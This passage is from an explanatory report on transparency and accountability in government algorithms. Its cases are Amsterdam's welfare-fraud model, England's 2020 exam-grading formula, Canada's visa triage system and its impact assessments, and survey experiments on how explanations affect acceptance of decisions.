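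In early November 2023, De Zwart formally advised the city to stop the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it later that month. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What outsiders could check

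When Lighthouse asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once. Elsewhere, the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get such material. Its reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person, which nobody outside the government could have done with SyRI.

Reporters could not determine from Amsterdam's model alone how it had treated real people, and privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters instead wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals for each group. The results confirmed the city's findings on nationality and gender. They also showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents than non-parents, a comparison the city had not made.

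The arrangement depended on trusting the city, which could have altered the totals. The reporters saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched internal documents. But the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, including the way it had split the data for training and testing. An independent auditor with access to the records would have been a stronger check.

Publishing information did not always keep the public well informed, either. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the national Algorithm Register of government algorithms, lists the model as out of use. But the text, last changed in September 2025, still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at selecting applications.

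### Back to the caseworkers

When the city ended the pilot, the decision went back to caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept because many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

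They are right that stopping an algorithm does not make a process fair. But their argument would be stronger if the model had done better than the caseworkers. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the caseworkers had, and found hardly any more errors than they did. Van der Vliet was not surprised that the caseworkers were biased, and said recipients had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the burden on recipients of documenting every change in their lives, and officials' distrust of recipients.

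Organisations disagree about whether welfare offices should profile applicants at all, and no change to the model could resolve this. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public algorithms, would allow profiling only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International opposes any use of AI for such decisions. Many recipients seem to share that view, and stronger procedural rights may not change it. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which offering benefit recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly. De Zwart suggested instead using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

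Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. The city had also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by then.

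## England's 2020 exam grades: a published formula that was rejected

The government cancelled England's summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had less than five months to find another way of grading A levels, the exams at 18 that decide most university places, and GCSEs, which pupils take at 16. It had no time for a pilot like Amsterdam's. Ministers wanted the overall spread of grades to stay close to that of earlier years.

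According to Ofqual's technical report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), schools had to send in the grade each pupil would most likely have got in the exam for every subject, and a rank order of the pupils. Teachers were generous, giving 13.9 percent of A-level entries an A*, the top grade, compared with 7.7 percent in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had pictured their pupils on a good day.

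Some schools graded more generously than others, so using these grades directly would have favoured pupils at the more generous schools. Research suggests that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings and replaced most of the grades with calculated ones.

### How the model set grades

For each subject in each school, the model predicted what share of pupils should reach each grade, then gave out the grades in rank order. The prediction for any grade was:

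P = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade or better in recent years (three years for A levels);
- p is the share of those past pupils who would have reached it if they had done as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results;
- q is the same national prediction for this year's pupils;
- r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could trace, in the past or this year, whichever is lower.

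The formula starts with the school's past results and raises or lowers them if this year's pupils have better or worse GCSE results than their predecessors. In Ofqual's example, 6.7 percent of a school's past pupils had earned an A*. The national prediction was 5.2 percent for those pupils and 6.5 percent for this year's group, and r was 0.89. The formula gives 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9 percent. That is 2.8 of the school's 35 pupils, so the top three got an A*. The exam boards then set national grade boundaries, which could change the grades of pupils who were close to the next grade.

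The teachers' own grades do not appear in the formula. They counted only in small groups, whose size Ofqual measured with an average of this year's and past numbers:

size = 2 / (1/pupils this year + 1/past pupils)

In groups of fewer than 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. For groups of 5 to 15, the model combined the teachers' grades with the formula's results, giving the teachers' grades less weight as the group got larger. Above 15, it used only the formula.

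### A class of ten

At a hypothetical school, ten pupils take the same A level every year. Of the last 30, none earned an A*, three got an A, nine a B, twelve a C and six something lower. The size is 2 / (1/10 + 1/30) = 15, just enough for the grades to come from the formula alone.

This year's best pupil, Maya, has GCSE results in the top tenth of the country. In the subject Ofqual uses as its example, 36.1 percent of pupils in that tenth get an A*. Her classmates and all the past pupils are in the fifth tenth from the top, where 0.5 percent get an A*. The exam boards have everyone's GCSE results, so r is 1.

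| Grade or better | Past results | Adjustment | Prediction | Pupils out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +3.6 | 3.6% | 0.4, rounded to 0 |
| A | 10% | +7.2 | 17.2% | 1.7, rounded to 2 |
| B | 40% | +6.8 | 46.8% | 4.7, rounded to 5 |
| C | 80% | +4.0 | 84.0% | 8.4, rounded to 8 |

Maya gets an A, unless the national boundaries shift in her favour. She makes up only a tenth of the class, so her excellent GCSEs add less than half a pupil to the predicted number of A*s. The school's record alone would have produced one A and three Bs. With her GCSEs factored in, the second-ranked pupil gets an A instead of a B, and the fifth-ranked gets a B instead of a C.

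If one of the 30 earlier pupils had earned an A*, the prediction would have been 6.9 percent, which rounds up to one pupil, and Maya would have got her A*. She would also have got it if the school had entered only three pupils a year and her teachers had graded her A*, because the formula was not used for groups that small.

### Who gained and who lost

The model set 39.1 percent of England's 718,276 A-level grades (about 281,000) below the teachers' assessments. It lowered 3.5 percent by two grades or more and raised about 2 percent. The share of grades at A or above still rose, from 25.2 percent in 2019 to 27.6 percent.

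Much of that increase came from small groups, where the teachers' generous grades counted. In Latin, 72 percent of schools had groups small enough to use the teachers' grades alone, and the share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In maths, 9 percent of schools had groups that small, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

| Type of school | A or better, 2019 | A or better, 2020 | Change in points |
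|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Small classes probably explain much of the gain at independent schools. Relative to their 2019 results, comprehensives gained about as much as independent schools (10 percent against 11). The colleges, which tend to teach large groups, had clearer reason to complain.

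Ofqual also compared pupils from different backgrounds with similar pupils in earlier years and found no evidence of bias. The gap at A or above between the least and most deprived thirds of pupils narrowed from 7.6 to 7.3 percentage points. The gap between pupils who qualified for free school meals and those who did not widened from 6.1 to 7.1 points, though it had been 6.7 in 2018. These small changes support Ofqual's claim that the model left existing gaps much as they were. They do not show whether the model lowered teachers' grades more often for poorer pupils, because Ofqual compared the results with those of earlier years.

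Ofqual tested the model's accuracy by using it to predict the 2019 grades. Among schools with at least ten entries in a subject, more than 90 percent of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That is a loose standard when a university place can depend on a single grade. Maya's A would count as accurate even if she would have earned an A*. The test also assumed that the rank orders were correct, but in 2020 they were teachers' judgments, so accuracy was probably lower. Ofqual points out that normal exams are imprecise too, because examiners often disagree about marks.

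### Disclosure, protest and withdrawal

Before the results came out, Ofqual consulted the public and issued guidance, videos and a fact sheet called *Standardising grades in summer 2020*, but it withheld the full method. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, says this was because time was short, regulators did not want to make pupils anxious, and they worried that schools would submit different grades if they knew how the model worked.

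Ofqual published the 319-page technical report on results day, 13 August. A school could use it to reconstruct most of the calculation, but a pupil could not, because the formula uses classmates' ranks and GCSE results and the grades of earlier pupils. Someone with a SCHUFA score needs only their own record.

Pupils protested in London and other cities, and the media reported grades far below what teachers had predicted. Pupils could not appeal themselves, but their school could if it or the exam board had made a mistake with the data, or if it could show that past results were a poor guide to the 2020 group. A school could not appeal just because its teachers thought a pupil deserved a better grade. Shortly before results day, the government promised that mock exam results could support an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August but suspended them the same day.

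On 17 August Ofqual gave up the calculated grades. Pupils received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms. Scotland had already abandoned its model, and Wales and Northern Ireland also dropped theirs.

### Why people rejected the grades

Sharon Witherspoon, vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, said that the lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students and threatened public trust in statistics (quoted in AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed*, 2020). The Office for Statistics Regulation also says that too few outside experts saw the methods in time. It had not checked them itself, and had said in a statement before the English results (2020) that regulating how public bodies use such models was not its role.

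Earlier publication would have helped, because someone could have worked out a case like Maya's while Ofqual could still change the rule. But secrecy was probably not the main problem. The protests came after Ofqual had published the method, and the teachers' grades that replaced it were less transparent. Ofqual had found that some schools gave teachers past results as a starting point while others used them to adjust the grades afterwards, and that some teachers never saw the final grades for their own classes. The switch still defused the protests, but it also lowered nobody's grade, so the more generous results may have mattered more than the method.

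Perhaps no method could have succeeded without exams. The Office for Statistics Regulation thinks it was always going to be extremely difficult for a model to win public confidence, and notes that all four UK nations failed. However, all four nations' models combined teachers' predictions and rankings with past attainment, so their failure is weak evidence against a method without those inputs. In January 2021, after the government had cancelled exams again, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

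The weak appeals process did real damage because regulators had done little to check individual results before releasing them and expected appeals to deal with any problems. Maya could have shown an appeal panel her coursework and mock exams, the kind of evidence from outside the model that Freiesleben and colleagues accept as grounds for reversing a decision. But universities were allocating places on results day, and no panel could have heard even a small fraction of 281,000 cases in time.

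The evidence best supports another explanation, that people objected to judging pupils by other people's results. This would explain why publishing the method did not calm them. It also fits the regulator's finding that a key cause of the anger was the belief that the model disadvantaged poorer pupils. Ofqual's averages showed little growth in existing gaps, but an able pupil at a school with poor past results could still lose a grade because of them. Late disclosure and weak appeals made matters worse because they left little chance to correct the formula or make exceptions.

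### An understandable rule can still be unacceptable

Ofqual could have given Maya a short and completely faithful explanation that she came first in her class, but the school's record and her class's GCSE results did not predict an A*. She would have understood it and had good reason to object. But it would have offered her no recourse, because a different grade would have required more successful earlier students at her school or stronger classmates. She could sit the exam in the autumn, but by then most university courses would have started.

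Ofqual correctly says in its defence that the model treated schools alike and that statistics influence grades every year. In a normal year, exam boards set grade boundaries partly by using pupils' earlier results to predict national performance. But each pupil still sits a paper, and the boundary is the same at every school, so an outstanding paper earns an A* anywhere. In 2020 the same work could earn an A* at one school and an A at another, so the model was unfair to Maya even though it was fair to schools on average.

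Credit scores also rely on what other people did, although a customer's points in SCHUFA's table depend on their own record. Even with that table, some people who understood a criterion rejected it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used averaged income to calculate welfare debts, was even simpler than Ofqual's formula. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The scheme divided her income by 26 and assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. It then demanded that she repay benefits. The arithmetic is easy to follow and the mistake is easy to see, but the scheme ran for years before the government conceded in court, in 2019, that averaged income alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. Ofqual's formula predicted something uncertain, whereas Robodebt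 replaced people's actual earnings with false figures. When a court approved another settlement in June 2026, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

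## Visa triage in Canada: disclosure to the public

Ofqual published its full method on the day pupils received their grades, whereas Canadian federal departments have to publish an assessment of an automated decision system before they start using it. One such assessment covers the system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which many people need to visit Canada for tourism, business or family. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which runs the system, has disclosed far more about it than the Dutch government did about SyRI, but it keeps the sorting rules secret.

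### How the system sorts applications

The department started with applications from China and India in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note*. The immigration lawyer Tao (2025), in *Fair Process*, describes how the models work, drawing partly on internal documents released under access-to-information law:

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out certain applications before the model sees them.
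2. Rules learned from about three years of past decisions sort the rest into three tiers.
3. The system automatically approves the eligibility of everyone in Tier 1, the most routine cases.
4. Officers assess the eligibility of everyone in Tiers 2 and 3, including whether they are likely to leave Canada when their visit ends.
5. Officers run security and criminal checks on all applicants and make the final decision.

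The learned rules form a decision tree. The model for China had 5 rules for Tier 1 and 159 for the other two tiers. IRCC wanted Tier 1 to contain only the kinds of applications that officers approve about 99 percent of the time. It sends a tenth of Tier 1 applications to an officer anyway as a quality check. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives one example of a routine case, a person whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.

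The department stresses that the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. It could still affect refusals indirectly. Suppose officers working without it would refuse 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, including only 30 of the 3,000 whom the system would place in Tier 1. With the system, officers assess the eligibility of the other 7,000 and refuse 1,970 of them, which is 28 percent instead of 20. An officer who refuses a larger share of applicants might become quicker to doubt a borderline case. IRCC says officers don't see the results of the sorting, but Tao points out that an officer who has to assess eligibility can work out that the file isn't in Tier 1.

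The rules also reproduce officers' past practices. In a brief to Parliament, Bellissimo Law Group called this particularly troubling because of continuing racism and bias in the immigration system. The training data for Amsterdam's welfare model raised the same concern.

Applicants can read a general account of the triage system online. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department keeps the rules internal to prevent fraud and protect security. It also says that IRCC doesn't use black boxes to decide applications, because its staff can easily follow if-then rules. But applicants can't see those rules, so the system is as closed to them as COMPAS was to Loomis.

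### How answers become an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an assessment. It applies to any system they use to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a person. A department's answers to a questionnaire determine how much the directive requires of it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring method. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80 percent of their points, the department deducts 15 percent from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

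For example, a system with 90 risk points has 53 percent of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If its safeguards are worth 62 points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system drops to Level II. The table shows how this changes the system's duties, as they stood before June 2025. The government amended the directive that month to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

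| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Review by outside experts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public notice | No | Yes | Yes, with documentation | Yes, with documentation |
| A human must make the final decision | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who must approve the system | Nobody further | Nobody further | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

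The directive also requires explanations. For the lowest-risk systems, a department only has to publish a general description of how it reaches common results. For riskier ones, it must give a plain-language explanation to each person it refuses. This duty fits the visa system badly because officers issue all the refusals, so IRCC can argue that there is no automated refusal to explain.

Departments score themselves, and they have a reason to prefer Level II to Level III. They are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer the less the department knows about it. According to Tao, no federal department had ever rated a system above Level II, not even one that uses facial recognition on people facing removal from Canada.

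### The assessment of the visa system

IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, lists the visa system at Level II. According to Tao, all the department's other systems with published assessments are also at Level II. One of them, which sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada, scored 52 points for risk and 35 for safeguards on an older version of the questionnaire, as reported in IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023). By comparison, a tool that helps prioritise employment insurance files scored 30 points for risk in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That put it at Level I, so the department running it needed neither a public notice nor an outside review.

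Level II on the current scale covers a wide range, from about 44 to 84 points, so one system can have nearly twice as many risk points as another and be subject to the same duties.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the answers behind the visa system's level, which reveal more than the level itself. IRCC wrote that the system had "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, reasoning that it only sorts and approves applications and follows the law. IRCC described bias tests, audit trails and records of officers overriding the system, but repeatedly noted that these materials were not public. It gave little detail about which facts the models use. The form encourages short answers, since only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation.

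Tao objects that IRCC thought mainly of disrupted travel plans and missed meetings, and did not consider people who need a visa to see their family or to reach Canada and claim refugee protection. This matters because the rating of the consequences helps determine the level.

The National Research Council, a government research body, conducted the outside review. Its experts praised the decision tree as transparent but suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. IRCC sensibly kept the tree because it was easier to explain, which means that publishing its rules would be informative to the public.

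The council did its review in 2018, so it could not have examined the model that IRCC introduced for the rest of the world in 2022. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review predates the directive and doesn't cover everything in it. Under the directive, departments must publish a review or a summary before they start using a system. IRCC released this one in January 2025, three years after it extended the system to all overseas applicants.

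### What applicants wanted to know

Das and colleagues compared these documents with what applicants discussed on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics by similarity of meaning. Three topics, with about 5 percent of the posts, dealt specifically with temporary resident visas. The researchers read and coded those posts by hand.

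People in the first group of posts were trying to understand refusals. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover on the way to Japan. The friend reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, but an officer refused the visa for insufficient finances. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Others answered questions like this with advice from experience, such as showing proof of property or an employer's letter granting leave.

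Another group of posts was about waiting times. Users reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, and compared it with their own waits to predict when they would get a decision. One user had applied for visas so that her parents could support her when her baby was born, and feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. In the remaining posts, users asked when and how to apply. An Afghan man living in Kuwait wanted to know whether to apply with his wife and children or alone, and how large a bank balance to show.

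The researchers conclude that IRCC's documents make the system understandable to auditors but not to applicants, who have to guess the criteria from each other's results. They also find that the documents describe the process as uniform, while applicants suspect that their nationality and travel history affect how it treats them. The assessment describes the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but it leaves out the harm caused by waiting, such as missing a birth, which a later visa cannot undo.

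Reddit users are not a representative sample, and deleted posts are missing from the data. The posts also contain more information about officers than about the sorting system. If an officer decided that 1,500 dollars was too little, publishing the full decision tree would not explain why. Applicants could use it to see whether their case was likely to get automatic approval, which might help the man in Kuwait plan. But most of the people asking about refusals needed the officer's reasons, and the impact assessment isn't designed to provide those.

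Das and colleagues also argue that the time savings go mostly to people whose cases were already easy. That is plausible, but they did not measure processing times. Tao mentions a 2023 audit of spousal sponsorship applications that seems to show only a small difference in speed between automated and manual eligibility checks.

### Reasons the courts accept

Refused applicants can ask Canada's Federal Court to review an officer's decision. The main rulings on software concern Chinook, a separate tool that displays application data in a spreadsheet and offers officers standard refusal reasons to edit. IRCC says that Chinook uses no AI and makes no decisions.

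In a case decided by the Federal Court (2023), Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to open a lift installation business in Canada, argued that AI had helped to decide his refusal. The officer had noted specific problems, such as his projection of over $540,000 in first-year profits without evidence of any clients. Justice Henry Brown rejected the argument, holding that the refusal had to be reasonable "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". Brown also accepted that AI had assembled some of the information for the officer, which conflicts with IRCC's description of Chinook.

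Applicants have done better when they challenged the officer's reasons instead of the tool. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five rulings. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes on a study permit were largely standard text. The judge said that such text was not automatically improper, but that the court had to be able to see that the officer had considered the facts. The court found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside. In *Khosravi*, the court criticised an officer for not responding meaningfully to a student's detailed study plan.

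In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer refused a self-employed workshop manager's application, doubting that the applicant had any good reason to study in Canada. The court set the refusal aside because the officer had ignored detailed evidence explaining the plan. But it did not make the government produce the officer's working notes or the Chinook spreadsheet, because the applicants could win without them. The Administrative Law Matters blog post *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says people are entitled to learn "not much at all" about such tools.

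This approach helps applicants by giving them a reason connected to their own evidence. It works less well for finding out whether a tool makes officers more likely to refuse applications, because courts consider each case separately and Chinook's spreadsheets are deleted every day. The judge in *Mehrara* warned that systematic deletion may not be good practice. None of the five rulings dealt with the visa sorting system, and applicants whose files it sends to an officer never receive a decision about that step that they could challenge.

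### Public registers

A register lists many systems so that people can find out which ones exist, whereas an impact assessment covers only one. Experts and other groups that the Canadian government consulted on the directive asked for a public register and for assessments that were easier to find, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*.

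IRCC's own list, *Uses of technology across the department*, shows which systems have no completed assessment. The tool that sorts study permit applications has no assessment because it only assigns files to officers. The system that can approve electronic travel authorisations without an officer has none because it is older than the requirement. The list gives Chinook's assessment as "in progress", although officers have used Chinook since 2018. The public can therefore read an assessment of a system that only approves people, but not of Chinook, which officers use when they write refusals.

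In the UK, public bodies describe their tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. One entry describes *DARAT*, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police's model for predicting domestic abuse. It explains that the police's existing questionnaire was not designed to make predictions and was poor at identifying the worst cases. It also says that the police judge the model's accuracy by reported crimes. This detail is useful because it lets a careful reader see a weakness in the model's measured accuracy. If the model predicts no harm and the victim never calls the police, the prediction counts as correct.

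The Dutch Algorithm Register's flattering entry on Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model shows the risk of relying on what institutions write about themselves. Registers need someone to check and update their entries, or they can mislead readers.

### Would applicants game the rules?

IRCC's main argument for secrecy is that people would adapt their applications to published rules. An internal policy guide that Tao cites raises the same concern. Whether the concern is justified depends on the rule. Nobody can fake an earlier Canadian visa, because IRCC can look it up in its own records. A rule about savings or employment would be easier to exploit with forged documents.

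Suppose 300 people learn such a rule and forge their way into Tier 1, alongside the 3,000 people in the earlier example. The quality check sends a tenth of these files, about 330, to officers, who would normally refuse about 1 percent of them. If the officers recognise the forgeries, they refuse about 33 files, or 10 percent. IRCC would notice the jump, but by then about 270 forgers would have had their eligibility approved. Security and criminal checks might not catch them either, so the concern is real for rules of this kind.

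Secrecy also carries risks. Reddit users already advise each other not to give any sign of wanting to immigrate later. Das and colleagues warn that guessing at the criteria may encourage people to misrepresent their circumstances, which would mean more checks and longer waits for everyone. IRCC could publish the rules that rely on its own records, withhold those that rely on easily forged evidence, and show all of them to independent reviewers. The risk of gaming doesn't justify hiding bias tests or approval rates by nationality, because applicants can't use those to forge anything.

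### Who has used the disclosures

Tao considers the directive a weak constraint that mostly serves the departments, and an internal IRCC document described it as a "low bar". The public gets no formal chance to comment on an assessment, and few of the required reviews are publicly available. Those that IRCC has published are mostly short summaries that the department wrote itself.

The disclosures have still been useful to specialists. Das and colleagues could identify what IRCC had left out only because it had published its answers. Lawyers have used the assessments alongside access-to-information requests and briefed Parliament on the system. But the most informative facts about the sorting, such as the number of rules and the 99 percent threshold, came from the requests, which often produce late and heavily redacted documents. Journalists got much further in Amsterdam, where the city cooperated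 with them.

That makes the Canadian assessment more than a formality, but it is mainly a starting point for people with the time and training to investigate further. Publishing the bias tests that IRCC says it has carried out would do more for accountability, because outsiders could then check the claim that the system treats people fairly. Refused applicants would gain more from specific refusal letters, which could have told the man with the four-hour layover how much money the officer expected him to have.

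## Survey experiments: do explanations make people accept decisions?

If Canada's immigration department wrote more specific refusal letters, applicants would know more, but they might not be more willing to accept the result. Researchers usually study acceptance with vignettes, which are short descriptions of imagined cases. They randomly assign participants to read a version with or without an explanation, then ask how fair or trustworthy the decision seems. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the explanation.

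### Publishing an algorithm or explaining it

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compares two kinds of transparency, which a government can provide separately. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can inspect it, for instance because the government has published the code. It is explained if people learn, in terms they can follow, why it produced a result.

The two scenarios were a refused visa, where officials have little room for their own judgment, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have much more. Explaining the algorithm raised trust more than making it accessible did, and some of the extra trust extended to the official who made the decision. But the effects differed between the scenarios, so a government can't assume that an explanation that reassures visa applicants will also reassure people it suspects of fraud.

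When Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China for *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, accessibility did raise trust, as did explanations. Transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. It isn't surprising that most people get little reassurance from code they cannot read, but they might be glad that experts can read it. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* as mixed. The case for explaining decisions therefore rests on firmer evidence than the claim that accessibility does little for trust.

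### Five versions of the same refusal

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) varied how much information the explanations contained. They showed 4,250 Germans three decisions by public authorities. The decisions concerned an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a student who had applied for a master's degree in psychology. Some participants read that a computer had made the decisions, and others saw an official's signature.

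Every version of the daycare letter refused the mother a place. The versions differed in what came next:

- no reason at all;
- an empty reason, that the office had followed the "applicable regulations";
- the general rule, that places depend on how much room the chosen centres have;
- the rule and the cause, that the chosen centres had no free places;
- the rule and a counterfactual, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further from home.

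Participants rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason added to the average rating, compared with giving no reason.

| Reason | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General rule | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Rule and cause | +1.22 | +0.82 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +1.10 | +0.74 |

Participants rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones whatever reason they were given, but the gap shrank from about 0.5 points to about 0.2 when the letter dealt with the person's own case.

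The content of an explanation clearly mattered, but uninformative explanations still had an effect. For automated decisions, an uninformative explanation had a quarter of the effect of one that gave the real cause, and for human decisions it had nearly half. In the university case, it had a larger effect than the actual admission rule (+0.51 against +0.17). A rule gives people something to disagree with, as SCHUFA found when it published its criteria.

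Causal and counterfactual explanations worked about equally well overall, but the causal explanation worked better in the daycare case. Telling a mother she should have looked further away may have sounded like blaming her for the refusal.

### Police advice, child protection and six everyday systems

Dutch researchers built a mock version of a system that the police use to give people recommendations. It was probably modelled on the police's crime-reporting tool, which assesses reports of online fraud such as fake web shops, according to ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021). In the first of two experiments, with 717 people, some participants learned about the procedure, others the rationale for the recommendation, and others both. All three explanations raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second experiment,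 with 1,005 people, tested giving participants specific instructions for getting the outcome they wanted.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) concludes that explanations in any form strengthen trust, perhaps because people see that the government has made an effort. But the explanations in the first experiment all had real content, so trust could have risen because people learned something useful. The result doesn't show that effort alone is enough.

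*Algorithmic governance* (2025) describes the same kind of experiment in Finland, where 3,245 citizens and 842 top-level public administrators evaluated automated decisions in child protection. Both groups saw the decisions as more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human kept some discretion, but the effects were larger among the administrators. Officials who judge by their own reactions could therefore overestimate how much transparency will reassure the families concerned.

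Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) found smaller benefits in *Explaining Algorithms*, a survey of representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six systems from fields including finance, health, employment and online shopping. Everyone read a neutral description, and some also read a non-technical explanation. The explanation made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide, but they still worried about privacy. Most of the effect came from people liking the systems more, and less of it from changes in what they believed about them, which suggests the explanations worked more by reassuring people than by informing them.

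### Losing in court

The most striking recent result concerns appeals. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. A press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), gives these averages on seven-point scales:

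| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

The researchers also asked whether people felt the process was fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. This is weaker evidence than the averages, because participants who felt more respected may simply have been more trusting, but it fits the older research on procedural justice.

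### Why the effects differ

Explanations had the largest effects in experiments where people imagined a decision going against them and the comparison group was told nothing about the reasons. People in that position already want to know why, and an explanation tells them. In the survey of six systems, nobody had received a decision, and even the comparison group had read a description, so an explanation had less to add.

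Whether an explanation makes people accept a decision also depends on the task. A visa may be refused because a document is missing, whereas a suspicion of fraud is a judgment about a person's honesty, and explaining the algorithm may not settle whether that judgment is right.

The effect of an explanation may depend on how much people already trust the institution. Someone who trusts the police may not need an explanation, and someone who distrusts the welfare office may not believe one. Amsterdam's benefit recipients opposed a model that was unusually easy to explain because they did not want the city to profile them at all. These comparisons are only suggestive, since the studies also differ in country, questions and scales.

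### Fewer appeals can be good or bad

A drop in appeals doesn't show whether the people who gave up had good grounds to appeal, though an overworked court might welcome it. Suppose an office refuses benefits to 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and everyone refused by mistake would win on appeal. Without explanations, half of those refused correctly and half of those refused by mistake appeal. The office then tries two kinds of explanatory letter, one that makes everyone equally more willing to accept the refusal and one that helps people see whether the office has made a mistake.

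| | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Soothing letter | 234 | 26 | 260 |
| Informative letter | 180 | 80 | 260 |

Both letters cut appeals to 260, so a survey that measured only the average intention to appeal would find no difference between them. But appeals correct 80 mistakes when the office sends the informative letter and 26 when it sends the soothing one, which is fewer than if it had given no explanation.

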